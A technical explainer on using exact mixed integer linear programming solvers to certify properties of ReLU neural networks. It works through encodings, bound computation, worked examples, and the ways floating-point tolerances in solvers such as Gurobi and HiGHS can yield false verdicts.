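# Exact mixed integer linear programming solvers and the certification of neural network properties

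## What it means to certify a network property with a solver

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Testing usually cannot prove this because the set has far too many inputs to try one by one. One way to obtain a proof is to write the network and the property together as a mixed integer linear program (MILP) and run a general-purpose solver on it. A MILP is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Most MILP solvers compute with rounded numbers and accept small violations of the constraints, so their results may be wrong. Exact solvers return answers free of rounding error but run more slowly.

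### The network and the property

A feed-forward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to every entry. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer computes z₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) from the input x, the next computes z₂ = ReLU(W₂z₁ + b₂), and so on up to the last layer, which normally has no ReLU. A classifier outputs one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score.

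Every neuron in a ReLU network is in one of two phases. It is active when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its output is zero. Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, the network reduces to a single linear function of its input, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, treats this piecewise linearity as the foundation of the branch-and-bound methods described below. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, so checking them one at a time is impractical for all but the smallest networks.

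The standard example of a property is local robustness. Given an image x that the network labels correctly and a radius ε, the network is locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. This means the correct label must score higher than every other label at every such x′. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, checked a classifier of handwritten digits for local robustness, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. They found an adversarial example (a slightly altered image that the network mislabels) for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate of robustness for all the others.

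Tjeng and colleagues' method can check properties other than robustness. It applies whenever the set of inputs is defined by linear inequalities, or is a union of sets defined that way, and the property joins linear inequalities on the outputs using "and" and "or". For example, it can check whether a controller's output stays below 5 whenever two sensor readings lie within given ranges.

These properties are claims about every input in a region, but a solver looks for a single point that satisfies a list of constraints. To certify a property, we therefore give the solver its negation. The constraints describe a counterexample, which is an input in the permitted region for which the network's output breaks the property. If the solver finds such a point, the property is false, and if the program is infeasible, no such point exists and the property holds. *The 7th International Verification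 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the field's annual competition uses the same convention. Its specification files define a counterexample to each property, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing meets the definition.

Equivalently, the solver can minimise the margin over the permitted region, where the margin at x′ is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The network is robust if the minimum is above zero. The solver does not need to find the minimum, because any proven lower bound above zero is enough.

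### Linear programs, relaxations and branch and bound

A linear program (LP) minimises a linear function of several variables subject to linear inequalities. Methods such as the simplex algorithm routinely solve very large LPs. A mixed integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) write a MILP as minimising cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, where each variable has a lower and an upper limit and xᵢ is a whole number for every i in a chosen set. Here x contains all the program's variables, including the network's inputs and the values of its neurons.

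Integer variables can express a choice. For a ReLU neuron, a variable restricted to 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is inactive or active, and a few inequalities tie that variable to the neuron's input and output. This is called the big-M encoding, and it requires known limits on the neuron's input. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) notes that the encoding represents the ReLU exactly when those limits are valid.

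The same 0–1 variables make the problem hard. If they may also take fractional values such as 0.4, the problem becomes an ordinary LP, called the LP relaxation. The relaxation allows every solution the MILP allows, so its minimum is a proven lower limit on the true minimum, called a dual bound. When the dual bound is too weak to decide the question, the solver uses branch and bound. It splits the problem in two by setting one of the 0–1 variables to 0 in one part and to 1 in the other, then solves a relaxation for each part. It discards a part once its bound decides the question there, and otherwise splits it again.

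A network with a single input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show the steps. Suppose that the margin of the correct label over its only rival is

m = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The smallest margin is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the property holds. The LP relaxation, however, replaces the graph of ReLU(x) with a filled triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At x = 0.5, the triangle allows the first neuron any output from 0.5 to 0.75, and an output of 0.75 lowers the margin to −0.15, the minimum of the relaxation. No input to the network produces this margin, but the solver cannot yet certify the property because the dual bound is negative.

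The solver now branches on the first neuron. If the neuron is inactive (x ≤ 0), its output is zero and the margin is at least 0.6. If it is active, its output equals x exactly, and the relaxation for this case has a minimum of 0.1. Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover every permitted input, which completes the proof.

In the worst case each split doubles the work, and there may be as many splits as neurons. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, caution against giving this result too much weight. They cite measurements showing that MILP solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. On one digit classifier trained for robustness,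 Tjeng and colleagues' program explored fewer than two nodes of the search tree per image on average, though other networks and larger radii can be much harder.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. Murray (2026) uses this definition for robustness in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample for every property it is given.

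A verifier can be sound without being complete. In the example above, a tool that solved only the first relaxation would have obtained −0.15 and returned "unknown", which is unhelpful but not false. Incomplete verifiers like this one compute with a region that contains all the outputs the network can produce and some that it cannot. They are fast but leave some true properties unproven. MILP with branch and bound is complete in principle, although Tjeng and colleagues note that a time limit makes any complete verifier incomplete.

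Soundness matters far more than completeness for certification, and VNN-COMP's scoring reflects this: a correct verdict earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing and an incorrect verdict loses 150. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on propagating bounds quickly through the network on graphics processors, combined with its own branch and bound. Its developers still use a MILP formulation for smaller networks, and some benchmarks require a licence for Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver.

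In theory, the MILP approach is sound and complete, but this assumes that the solver computes with real numbers, which almost no solver does.

### Rounded numbers and tolerances

Computers normally store real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The double-precision format that MILP solvers use keeps 53 binary digits, or roughly 15 to 16 decimal digits. Each operation rounds its result to the nearest number the format can represent. For a format with p significant binary digits, the relative error of one rounding is at most the unit roundoff, u = 2⁻ᵖ, unless the result is very small or very large. In double precision, u is about 10⁻¹⁶. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, p is 24 and u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

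Numbers such as 0.1 and 1/3 have no exact binary floating-point form. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, slightly more than the stored value of 0.3. A solver that tested the constraint x + y ≤ 0.3 with no tolerance would therefore reject the point x = 0.1, y = 0.2, even though it satisfies the constraint in exact arithmetic.

Floating-point solvers avoid such absurdities with tolerances. A tolerance is the largest violation that the solver ignores. *Numerics in LP and MIP solvers* (Gleixner, 2024) gives a typical range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver counts a variable as a whole number if it is within the integrality tolerance of the nearest whole number. AIMMS's *GUROBI MIP Integrality* lists the default for this tolerance as 10⁻⁵. The default tolerance for violating a constraint is 10⁻⁶, according to Gurobi.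 These tolerances are much larger than the rounding error of a single operation. For example, 10⁻⁶ is about nine billion times the unit roundoff of double precision.

Setting the tolerances close to zero can lead to false certification. AIMMS, which sells modelling software that runs Gurobi, warns that with too small a value the solver may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible, which in verification means that the property is certified. Leaving the tolerances in place relaxes the constraints and so changes the problem being solved. Ladner and colleagues observe that a specification with no counterexample can acquire one when its constraints are loosened, so two tools could return opposite verdicts and both count as correct. For 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input constraints of a counterexample. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that its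 developers cannot supply a mathematical proof that the solution to a MILP is optimal.

Rational arithmetic avoids rounding. It stores each number as a fraction of two whole numbers of any length, so 1/10 + 2/10 is exactly 3/10. It also represents every floating-point number exactly, because each is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two. But the numerators and denominators grow as the calculation proceeds. Eifler and Gleixner (2021), in *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming*, describe doing every step in fractions as prohibitively slow in general. Practical exact solvers therefore do many of their calculations in floating point and ensure that the final result holds in rational arithmetic with zero tolerance. A later section explains how. SCIP, an open-source solver from a largely academic group, gained an exact mode of this kind in version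 10.0 in November 2025.

### Where a wrong verdict can come from

A certificate can be false because of errors in the encoding of the network, errors in the solver's arithmetic, or differences between the network that runs and the network in the proof. An exact solver removes only the arithmetic errors.

*The encoding.* The solver works from a list of inequalities and cannot check whether they describe the right network. Somebody may have saved the weights with too few digits or miscalculated the limits on a neuron's input. If the constant in the earlier example is 0.45 instead of 0.6, the smallest margin is −0.05, and x = 0.5 is a counterexample. But if the encoding wrongly limits the first neuron's input to at most 0.4, it excludes x = 0.5, and the smallest remaining margin is 0.05. The solver will then certify a false property even if it makes no errors itself.

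Even when the inequalities are right, tiny rounding errors can accumulate until a solver reports a poor solution as optimal or a feasible program as infeasible, as Eifler and Gleixner describe. In verification, a false report of infeasibility is more dangerous than a false counterexample, because it produces a false certification and leaves no point to test. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, and the competition's organisers do so. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) says that formal verification tools have to use exact rational arithmetic for their linear programs, although it is slow, because they need guarantees about numerical error.

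The MILP describes the network in real arithmetic, without rounding. The deployed network is a program on particular hardware that rounds after nearly every operation, so the order of operations can affect its output. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such differences to construct pairs of images for which a MILP verifier running on Gurobi reported robustness, although the network as executed gave the two images different labels. The solver's own rounding may be partly responsible for these failures, but exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have been a complete defence. Murray found similar counterexamples to certificates from a certifier that is itself formally verified and computes entirely in rational numbers.

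## Writing the network and the property as an exact program

Even an exact solver cannot detect a wrong encoding, so the program has to be right. Writing it takes four steps: reading the weights as exact fractions, computing bounds on the input of every neuron, writing the ReLU constraints, and stating the negation of the property.

### Reading the weights as fractions

Every weight in a trained network's file is a floating-point number and therefore a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Setting a weight to 0.1 in the 32-bit format stores 13421773/2²⁷, which equals 0.100000001490116119384765625. The mixed integer program should contain this fraction. Most programming languages can produce it directly; in Python, the method `as_integer_ratio` returns the numerator and denominator.

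Exporting the weights as decimal text is a common way to lose this exactness. Nine significant digits are enough to recover the original weight if the program reading the text converts it back to the 32-bit format, but an exact reader doesn't do this conversion. It reads 0.100000001 as 100000001/10⁹, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ smaller than the stored weight. To preserve the weight exactly, the text must include every digit and the solver's file reader must keep them all, which a later section discusses.

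The numbers that define the input region should also be exact fractions. A pixel with brightness 37 on a scale of 0 to 255 becomes 37/255, which has no finite binary form, and a radius of 0.1 should enter the program as 1/10.

Convolutions and average pooling are linear, so they need only linear equations. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step, is also linear once training has finished, as Tjeng and colleagues point out. However, it divides by a square root, which is usually irrational and so cannot be written exactly as a fraction. The solution is to merge the rescaling into the neighbouring weights, store the merged weights, and use them in both the proof and the software that runs the network.

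The resulting program describes the network in real arithmetic. For networks that run in whole-number arithmetic, *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, encodes the rounded computation. This approach belongs with the later discussion of deployed networks.

### Computing limits on every neuron's input

Let s be the input of a neuron and z = ReLU(s) its output. The big-M encoding requires numbers l and u such that l ≤ s ≤ u for every permitted input to the network. Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to get them. If s = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b, where the zᵢ are outputs of the previous layer, then u is b plus the sum of the largest values of the terms wᵢzᵢ, each computed from the upper limit on zᵢ if wᵢ is positive and the lower limit if wᵢ is negative. Swapping the upper and lower limits gives l. Applying the ReLU to l and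 u gives limits on z, which are then used to calculate l and u for the next layer.

Ordinary rounding can make these limits invalid. Suppose s = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is at most 0.1 and x₂ is at most 0.7, both stored in double precision. The computer returns 0.7999999999999999 for the sum, which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ less than the exact sum of the two stored numbers. A program that uses this value as the upper limit on s leaves out a small part of the permitted inputs. That part may well contain no counterexample, but the proof no longer covers every input.

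Directed rounding avoids the problem by rounding every operation up, or every operation down, so that the error has a known sign. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, round down when computing lower limits and up when computing upper limits. In the example, rounding up gives the next double-precision number, which is slightly above the exact sum. Tsao and Talbot note that the verifier PyRAT uses directed rounding on ordinary processors but lacks the same guarantee on graphics processors, where it relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that cannot set the rounding direction.

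Rational arithmetic also works, although the fractions grow longer with every layer. Since a limit only has to be valid, one can round a long fraction to a nearby short one, up for an upper limit and down for a lower limit. For example, an upper limit of 0.73128… can become 3/4. This loosens the limit slightly but keeps the numbers in the program short.

Interval arithmetic treats the inputs of a neuron as independent of each other. They are independent in the first layer, so the limits there are the best possible, but the limits get looser in deeper layers. Maximising and minimising s over the LP relaxation of all the earlier layers gives tighter limits, but requires solving two linear programs per neuron. A floating-point solver may report a maximum that is slightly too low, so the limit needs to be checked. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* describes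 using certificates to validate floating-point results in exact rational arithmetic.

The certificate for an upper limit on cᵀv is a list of multipliers, one for each constraint. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives the rule for constraints Av ≤ β, where v contains all the variables. If a vector of multipliers p satisfies p ≥ 0 and pᵀA = cᵀ exactly, then cᵀv ≤ pᵀβ for every v that satisfies the constraints. This is because adding non-negative multiples of true inequalities gives another true inequality. The solver can find the multipliers by any method, provided that the check uses fractions.

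### The big-M constraints and their proof

If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive for every permitted input and the program needs only z = 0. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and the program needs only z = s. Both kinds of neuron are called stable and need no binary variable. An invalid limit is particularly damaging here because, if rounding turns a tiny positive u into zero, the program fixes the neuron as inactive even though some inputs activate it.

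An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u. It gets a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is active, and four inequalities:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u·a
- z ≤ s − l(1 − a)

Tjeng et al. and Gokavarapu both prove that these constraints are equivalent to z = ReLU(s). The proof is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose first that some s, z and a satisfy the constraints. If a = 0, the third inequality gives z ≤ 0, and z ≥ 0, so z = 0. The second inequality then gives s ≤ 0, so z = ReLU(s). If a = 1, the fourth inequality gives z ≤ s, and z ≥ s, so z = s. Since z ≥ 0, s is not negative, and again z = ReLU(s).

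Conversely, take any s between l and u and let z = ReLU(s). If s ≤ 0, set a = 0. The only inequality that is not immediate is the fourth, which becomes 0 ≤ s − l and holds because s ≥ l. If s > 0, set a = 1. The third inequality becomes s ≤ u, which also holds. (At s = 0 either value of a works, which does no harm.)

Only the second direction uses the limits. A wrong value of l or u can remove a real counterexample, as the limit of 0.4 did in the earlier example, but it cannot create a false one, because every point that satisfies the constraints exactly still corresponds to a real run of the network. Limits that are too wide keep the encoding correct and only slow the solver down, so it is always safe to widen them when in doubt.

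The encodings of all the unstable neurons, together with the linear equation that defines each s, exactly describe the whole network on the permitted region.

### Stating the negated property

MILP constraints are non-strict, so they can require y ≥ 5 but not y > 5. Whether this is a problem depends on the property.

If the property is that an output y stays below 5, its negation is y ≥ 5. This condition is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, so it can go into the program unchanged.

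If the property is that y is at most 5, its negation is y > 5, a strict inequality that a mixed integer linear program cannot contain. Using y ≥ 5 instead would count an output of exactly 5 as a counterexample, although the property allows it, and using y ≥ 5.000001 would miss any violation smaller than one millionth. The exact approach is to leave the condition out, maximise y and compare the result with 5 as fractions. Any proven upper bound of 5 or less is enough to prove the property. When the maximum is exactly 5, a floating-point result of 5.000000 is not enough, because rounding could hide a maximum slightly above 5.

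Local robustness is one of the convenient properties, since it requires a margin above zero and its negation is "margin at most 0". Tsao and Talbot state it this way. Tjeng and colleagues instead define a counterexample by a strict inequality, in which the correct label scores lower than some other label. Their formula does not count ties as failures, but a classifier has to break ties somehow and may choose the wrong label. The closed condition is safer because it counts ties as counterexamples.

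With several rival labels, the negation is that the margin over at least one of them is zero or less. All the constraints of a MILP must hold together, so it cannot state this "or" directly. One option is to write a separate program for each rival and show that all are infeasible. Tjeng and colleagues instead use a single program containing the maximum of the scores, with one binary variable for each label that could attain it. They first discard any label whose score has a valid upper limit no higher than a valid lower limit on another label's score, because the first score cannot exceed the other. On their main digit classifier, this removed between six and seven labels per image on average.

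### A worked example with two neurons

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, whose inputs are s₁ = x and s₂ = x + 1/4. The output is y = ReLU(s₁) − ReLU(s₂), and the claim is that y is below 1/8. All the numbers are already exact fractions.

Interval arithmetic gives −1 ≤ s₁ ≤ 1 and −3/4 ≤ s₂ ≤ 5/4. Both neurons are unstable, so each needs a binary variable:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
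|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₂ ≥ 0 |
| z₁ ≥ x | z₂ ≥ x + 1/4 |
| z₁ ≤ a₁ | z₂ ≤ (5/4)a₂ |
| z₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁ | z₂ ≤ x + 1/4 + (3/4)(1 − a₂) |

The negated claim is the closed condition z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1/8. Equivalently, the solver can maximise z₁ − z₂ and stop once it proves an upper bound below 1/8.

The LP relaxation lets a₁ and a₂ take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the two upper inequalities for z₁ eliminates a₁ and gives 2z₁ ≤ x + 1, so z₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. This is the upper edge of the triangle that replaces the graph of the ReLU. Adding the two lower inequalities for z₂ and halving the result gives z₂ ≥ x/2 + 1/8. Subtracting this from the bound on z₁ gives z₁ − z₂ ≤ 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. In the certificate described above, this bound uses a multiplier of 1/2 for each of the four inequalities and zero for the rest.

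The relaxation attains 3/8 at x = −1/4, with z₁ = 3/8, a₁ = 3/8 and z₂ = 0. In the real network both neurons output zero at this input, so y = 0. The point is not a counterexample, but the bound is above 1/8, so the claim remains open.

The solver branches on the first neuron. With a₁ = 0, the constraints force z₁ = 0 and x ≤ 0, so the output is −z₂, which is at most 0. With a₁ = 1, the constraints force z₁ = x, and since z₂ ≥ x + 1/4, the output is at most −1/4. Both bounds are below 1/8, so the solver has proved the claim without branching on the second neuron.

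The two bounds also prove that y is at most 0, and y equals 0 at x = −1/2. Adding y ≥ 0 to the program therefore leaves a feasible point, and anyone who treated that point as a counterexample would wrongly reject the claim. Maximising y gives exactly 0, which proves the claim.

### What tight limits are worth

Tjeng and colleagues established much of this procedure in 2017 with their verifier, MIPVerify. It first computed limits by interval arithmetic, then solved linear programs only for neurons whose phase was still undecided, since tightening the limits of a stable neuron gains nothing. It computed the limits over the small region around each image rather than over all possible images, which made most neurons stable. In one digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image remained unstable.

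Tjeng and colleagues removed one idea at a time to measure the value of each. The full method took 3.52 seconds per image on average. Using linear programs from the start raised this to 7.77 seconds, and computing the limits over all possible images raised it to about 58 seconds. Replacing the separate limits l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, had the largest effect. This encoding is valid and earlier verifiers had used it, but it raised the average time to 4,598 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing limits.

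The number of unstable neurons predicted running time much better than network size did. A second classifier with the same architecture but different training had about 546 unstable neurons per image and took 136 seconds to verify. MIPVerify handled a network with 107,496 ReLUs, reaching its time limit on only 0.31% of images.

These times come from an old version of Gurobi, so mainly their ratios matter. The runs also used floating-point arithmetic throughout, and the next section describes attacks on MIPVerify that exploit this. An exact program can reuse all of MIPVerify's ideas if it computes the limits safely.

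### Stronger constraints for a single neuron

The relaxation in the two-neuron example was too loose, which is a reason to look for tighter constraints. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, studied how tight the constraints for a single neuron can be. They call a formulation ideal if the binary variables have whole-number values at every corner of its LP relaxation. Such a formulation gives the tightest possible relaxation of the neuron.

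The big-M encoding of a ReLU with one input variable is already ideal, so no better formulation of either neuron alone could improve the bound of 3/8. The bound is loose because the two neurons are treated separately, and closing the gap takes a constraint that links them. One is easy to find here because s₂ is always larger than s₁, which implies z₂ ≥ z₁. Adding this constraint proves that y is at most 0 without branching. Anderson and colleagues caution that ideal formulations of individual neurons need not combine into an ideal formulation of the network.

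The big-M encoding of even a single neuron becomes loose when the neuron has several inputs. For example, the neuron y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1, has a true output of 0 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but the encoding's linear relaxation allows 0.25. The inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂ holds for all inputs in this range and excludes this point. The gap grows with the number of inputs. For a neuron that adds n inputs, each between −γ and γ, the big-M relaxation can allow an output of γn/2 at a point where the tightest relaxation allows only 0.

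Anderson and colleagues' remedy is a family of inequalities, one for each subset I of the inputs with non-zero weights. For positive weights wᵢ and inputs between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, the inequality is

y ≤ Σ(i in I) wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) + (b + Σ(i not in I) wᵢUᵢ)·a,

and for a negative weight Lᵢ and Uᵢ change places. Taking I as empty or as the full set gives back the two upper inequalities of the big-M encoding. In the example above, I = {2} gives y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a, which together with y ≤ 0.5a yields y ≤ 0.5x₂.

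A neuron with n inputs has up to 2ⁿ of these inequalities, too many to write down. But finding the most violated inequality at any point the relaxation returns takes one pass through the inputs, because each input can be placed inside or outside I independently, whichever makes the right-hand side smaller. The solver therefore starts with the big-M encoding and adds inequalities as needed.

The extra inequalities can greatly reduce solving time. Anderson and colleagues tested 100 robustness questions on a small digit classifier, using Gurobi with a 30-minute limit. The average time was 174 seconds with the extra inequalities and 1,233 seconds with the plain big-M encoding, which failed to finish on 79 of the questions. These are floating-point results, and the speed-up may be smaller in an exact solver, which would have to handle the additional inequalities in fractions. Each inequality also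 depends on the previous layer's limits Lᵢ and Uᵢ and is only as reliable as they are, but any inequality can safely be left out.

### Using fewer binary variables

Some unstable neurons do not need a binary variable. In the two-neuron example, maximising z₁ − z₂ pushes z₂ down to the larger of its two lower limits, 0 and x + 1/4, which is exactly ReLU(s₂). The upper inequalities for z₂ and the variable a₂ are therefore unnecessary. The first neuron still needs a₁ because z₁ has the opposite sign in the objective, so the maximisation pushes it up, and without a₁ it could exceed ReLU(s₁).

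Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, turn this observation into a general method. They write ReLU(s) as (s + |s|)/2 and show that, when minimising, an absolute value in the objective needs a binary variable only if its coefficient is negative. When maximising, it needs one only if its coefficient is positive. An absolute value inside a constraint needs a binary variable whatever the sign of its coefficient, so the direct saving is limited to the last hidden layer. Each unstable neuron in that layer needs a binary variable for either the minimum or the maximum of an output but not for both, so computing the two together takes half as many. For a single property, the saving depends on the signs of the weights.

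The encoding alone gave a modest speedup. On the digit classifiers that Xu and colleagues tested with Gurobi, it reduced the average time by 1.8% to 23.5%, counting runs that reached the time limit. On a network with five layers of 50 neurons, the average fell from 586.5 to 537.1 seconds, and unfinished runs fell from 19 to 17 out of 100. Xu and colleagues write the standard encoding with a single constant M in place of l and u, the variant that severely slowed MIPVerify. The comparison therefore does not show how much their method would improve an encoding with separate limits.

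A verifier called LayerABS achieves larger savings by treating each intermediate layer in turn as if it were the last. This halves the number of binary variables in that layer while the verifier computes the layer's limits, and the tighter limits make more neurons stable in later layers. LayerABS reduced verification time by up to 58.3% compared with MIPVerify.

For an exact proof, dropping a binary variable in this way carries little risk. It removes constraints and adds none, so the program still allows every run of the network. Applying the rule to the wrong neuron would weaken the bound, and the solver might return a point that the network cannot produce, but it could not certify a false property. The intermediate limits in LayerABS, however, restrict the program, so they must be valid like any other limits.

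## How floating-point solvers reach wrong verdicts

A floating-point solver can accept a point that violates the constraints, which in verification produces a false counterexample. It can also discard every point that satisfies the constraints, which produces a false certification. Both errors can arise at almost any stage of solving.

### Constraints that are too loose or too tight

The big-M constraint z ≤ u·a, where u is an upper bound on an unstable neuron's input, should force the neuron's output z to zero when the neuron is inactive (a = 0). But with an integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the solver accepts a = 10⁻⁶ as zero, so if u = 1000, the constraint allows an output of 0.001. Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁵ allows 0.01. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this effect "trickle flow" and documents a setting that makes the solver look for solutions that remain nearly feasible after rounding.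 The setting makes trickle flows rarer and smaller but does not rule them out.

Dividing both sides of a constraint by 1000 also changes which points Gurobi accepts, because its tolerance for violating a constraint is absolute. If a = 0 and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the constraint z ≤ 1000a allows z to reach 10⁻⁶, but z/1000 ≤ a allows z to reach 0.001. Gleixner gives a similar example with a constant of 10⁶, in which the rescaled constraint allows a quantity that should be zero to reach 1.

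Later layers can amplify an erroneous neuron output of 0.001 until the margin turns negative, and the solver then reports a counterexample. Running the network on the reported input exposes the mistake, because the real neuron outputs zero. Rejecting the point does not prove the property, because the solver stopped searching when it found the point, and a genuine counterexample may lie in a part of the search tree it never explored. Unless the search resumes, the verifier has to return "unknown".

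An error in the other direction can be far smaller and do more damage. Let y = ReLU(x) with x between 0 and 1, and consider the claim that y is always below 1. The claim is false, since y = 1 at x = 1. Suppose that rounding has left the upper limit on y at 1 − 2⁻⁵³, the largest double-precision number below 1. A solver that maximises y then returns this limit, and the verifier certifies the claim. An exact solver given the same limit would return the same result. Because there is no counterexample to replay through the network, nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

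If the solver instead searched for a point with y ≥ 1, it could still find x = 1, because a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is larger than the missing 2⁻⁵³. The two errors cancel in that formulation only by luck.

### Errors before the search begins

Solvers change some of the data as they read it. According to its *List of options*, the open-source solver HiGHS treats matrix entries of size 10⁻⁹ or less as zero by default, and FICO's *MATRIXTOL* gives the same threshold for the commercial solver Xpress. Gurobi uses 10⁻¹³. Dropping such a small weight usually changes very little, but a later layer can magnify the change. For example, a network with z = ReLU(10⁻¹⁰x) and y = 10¹⁰z, where x lies between 0 and 1, outputs y = x. If the solver drops the small weight, the program describes a network whose output is always zero. The claim that y is always below 1/2 is true of that network but false of the original.

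Rounding the data before the solver reads it can also remove solutions. Gurobi's *Avoid Rounding of Input* gives the equations

x − 6y = 1 and 0.333x − 2y = 0.333.

The second equation is meant to be one third of the first, so every point on a line would satisfy both. Rounded to three digits, the equations have only one solution, x = 1, y = 0. If the constraints described counterexamples, the rounding would have removed all but one of them.

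With sixteen digits instead of three, Gurobi finds a leftover coefficient of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, treats it as zero and recovers the whole line of solutions. An exact solver uses 0.3333333333333333 as written, so it again finds only x = 1, y = 0. Careful input is therefore more important with exact solvers.

The next stage is presolve, in which the solver simplifies the program before branching. It may remove redundant constraints, tighten limits or fix variables. Gurobi's manual illustrates the risk with x + 10⁸y = −1, which has no solution when x and y must be at least zero. If the solver sets x = 0 and solves for y, it gets y = −10⁻⁸, which violates y ≥ 0 by less than the tolerance, so it reports the program as feasible. If it sets y = 0 instead, it gets x = −1 and reports infeasibility. Presolve can change the verdict because fixing a variable at its limit leaves no tolerance for that variable.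 The solver can thus return a counterexample with presolve off and a certificate with presolve on for the same file. In such cases, Gurobi advises tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and solving again, which often gives a consistent answer of "infeasible".

Rounding can also make the limits on the neurons' inputs slightly too tight. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, note that MIPVerify refines these limits with mixed integer programs that it stops early. Rounding in those programs can affect the main program before its search begins, and any error carries over into the limits for later layers.

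### Errors in the search tree

A branch-and-bound solver stops exploring part of the search tree for one of three reasons: the LP relaxation is infeasible, the dual bound is already enough to answer the question, or the relaxation's solution has integer values wherever the program requires them. Each of these decisions depends on rounded numbers. The choice of branching variable also depends on them, but a poor choice there only slows the search.

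The usual proof that a linear program is infeasible is a list of multipliers that combine its constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. In floating point the combination is only approximate, and badly scaled data can produce a contradiction where none exists. Gurobi's manual demonstrates this on a test problem named pilotnov, which has 2,172 variables and a minimum of about −4,497. A script multiplied or divided each column of the matrix by a random factor, which in theory changes only the units of the variables. Gurobi found the same minimum with factors of up to 10³ and with factors of up to 10⁷, but in the second case it warned that the solution violated the original constraints by as much as 839,220. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped almost at once and reported "Infeasible or unbounded model". The manual attributes this to fixed tolerances and changed scaling rather than a bug.

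The same manipulation is possible in networks. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged in real arithmetic. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore give a solver very different problems.

Gurobi reports the condition number, kappa, as a warning sign because it bounds how much an error in the right-hand side of a system of equations can affect the solution. On pilotnov, kappa was about 4 × 10⁷ before rescaling and 2 × 10¹⁷ after rescaling by factors of up to 10³, though the answer was still right. Gurobi also warns that severe ill conditioning can produce solutions that violate the constraints by more than the tolerance. *Decimal precision issues* (Kloimüllner, 2017) quotes a mild case from a user's log, a warning about a violation of 1.1405 × 10⁻⁶.

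A solver that minimises the margin stops when the gap between its best solution and its dual bound is small enough. By default, HiGHS stops at an absolute gap of 10⁻⁶ or a relative gap of 10⁻⁴. Suppose the best margin found so far is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the dual bound is −4 × 10⁻⁷. The gap is below 10⁻⁶, so the solver can report an optimal margin of 5 × 10⁻⁷. This positive value does not prove the property, because the true minimum could still be negative unless the dual bound is also positive.

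The dual bound can also be too high. Gurobi's default optimality tolerance is also 10⁻⁶, so the solver may stop even when raising a variable would still lower the objective by up to 10⁻⁶ per unit. If that variable can range from 0 to 1000, the true minimum of the relaxation may be 0.001 below the reported one. Unlike a tolerance on the constraints, this tolerance can therefore lead the solver to certify a false property.

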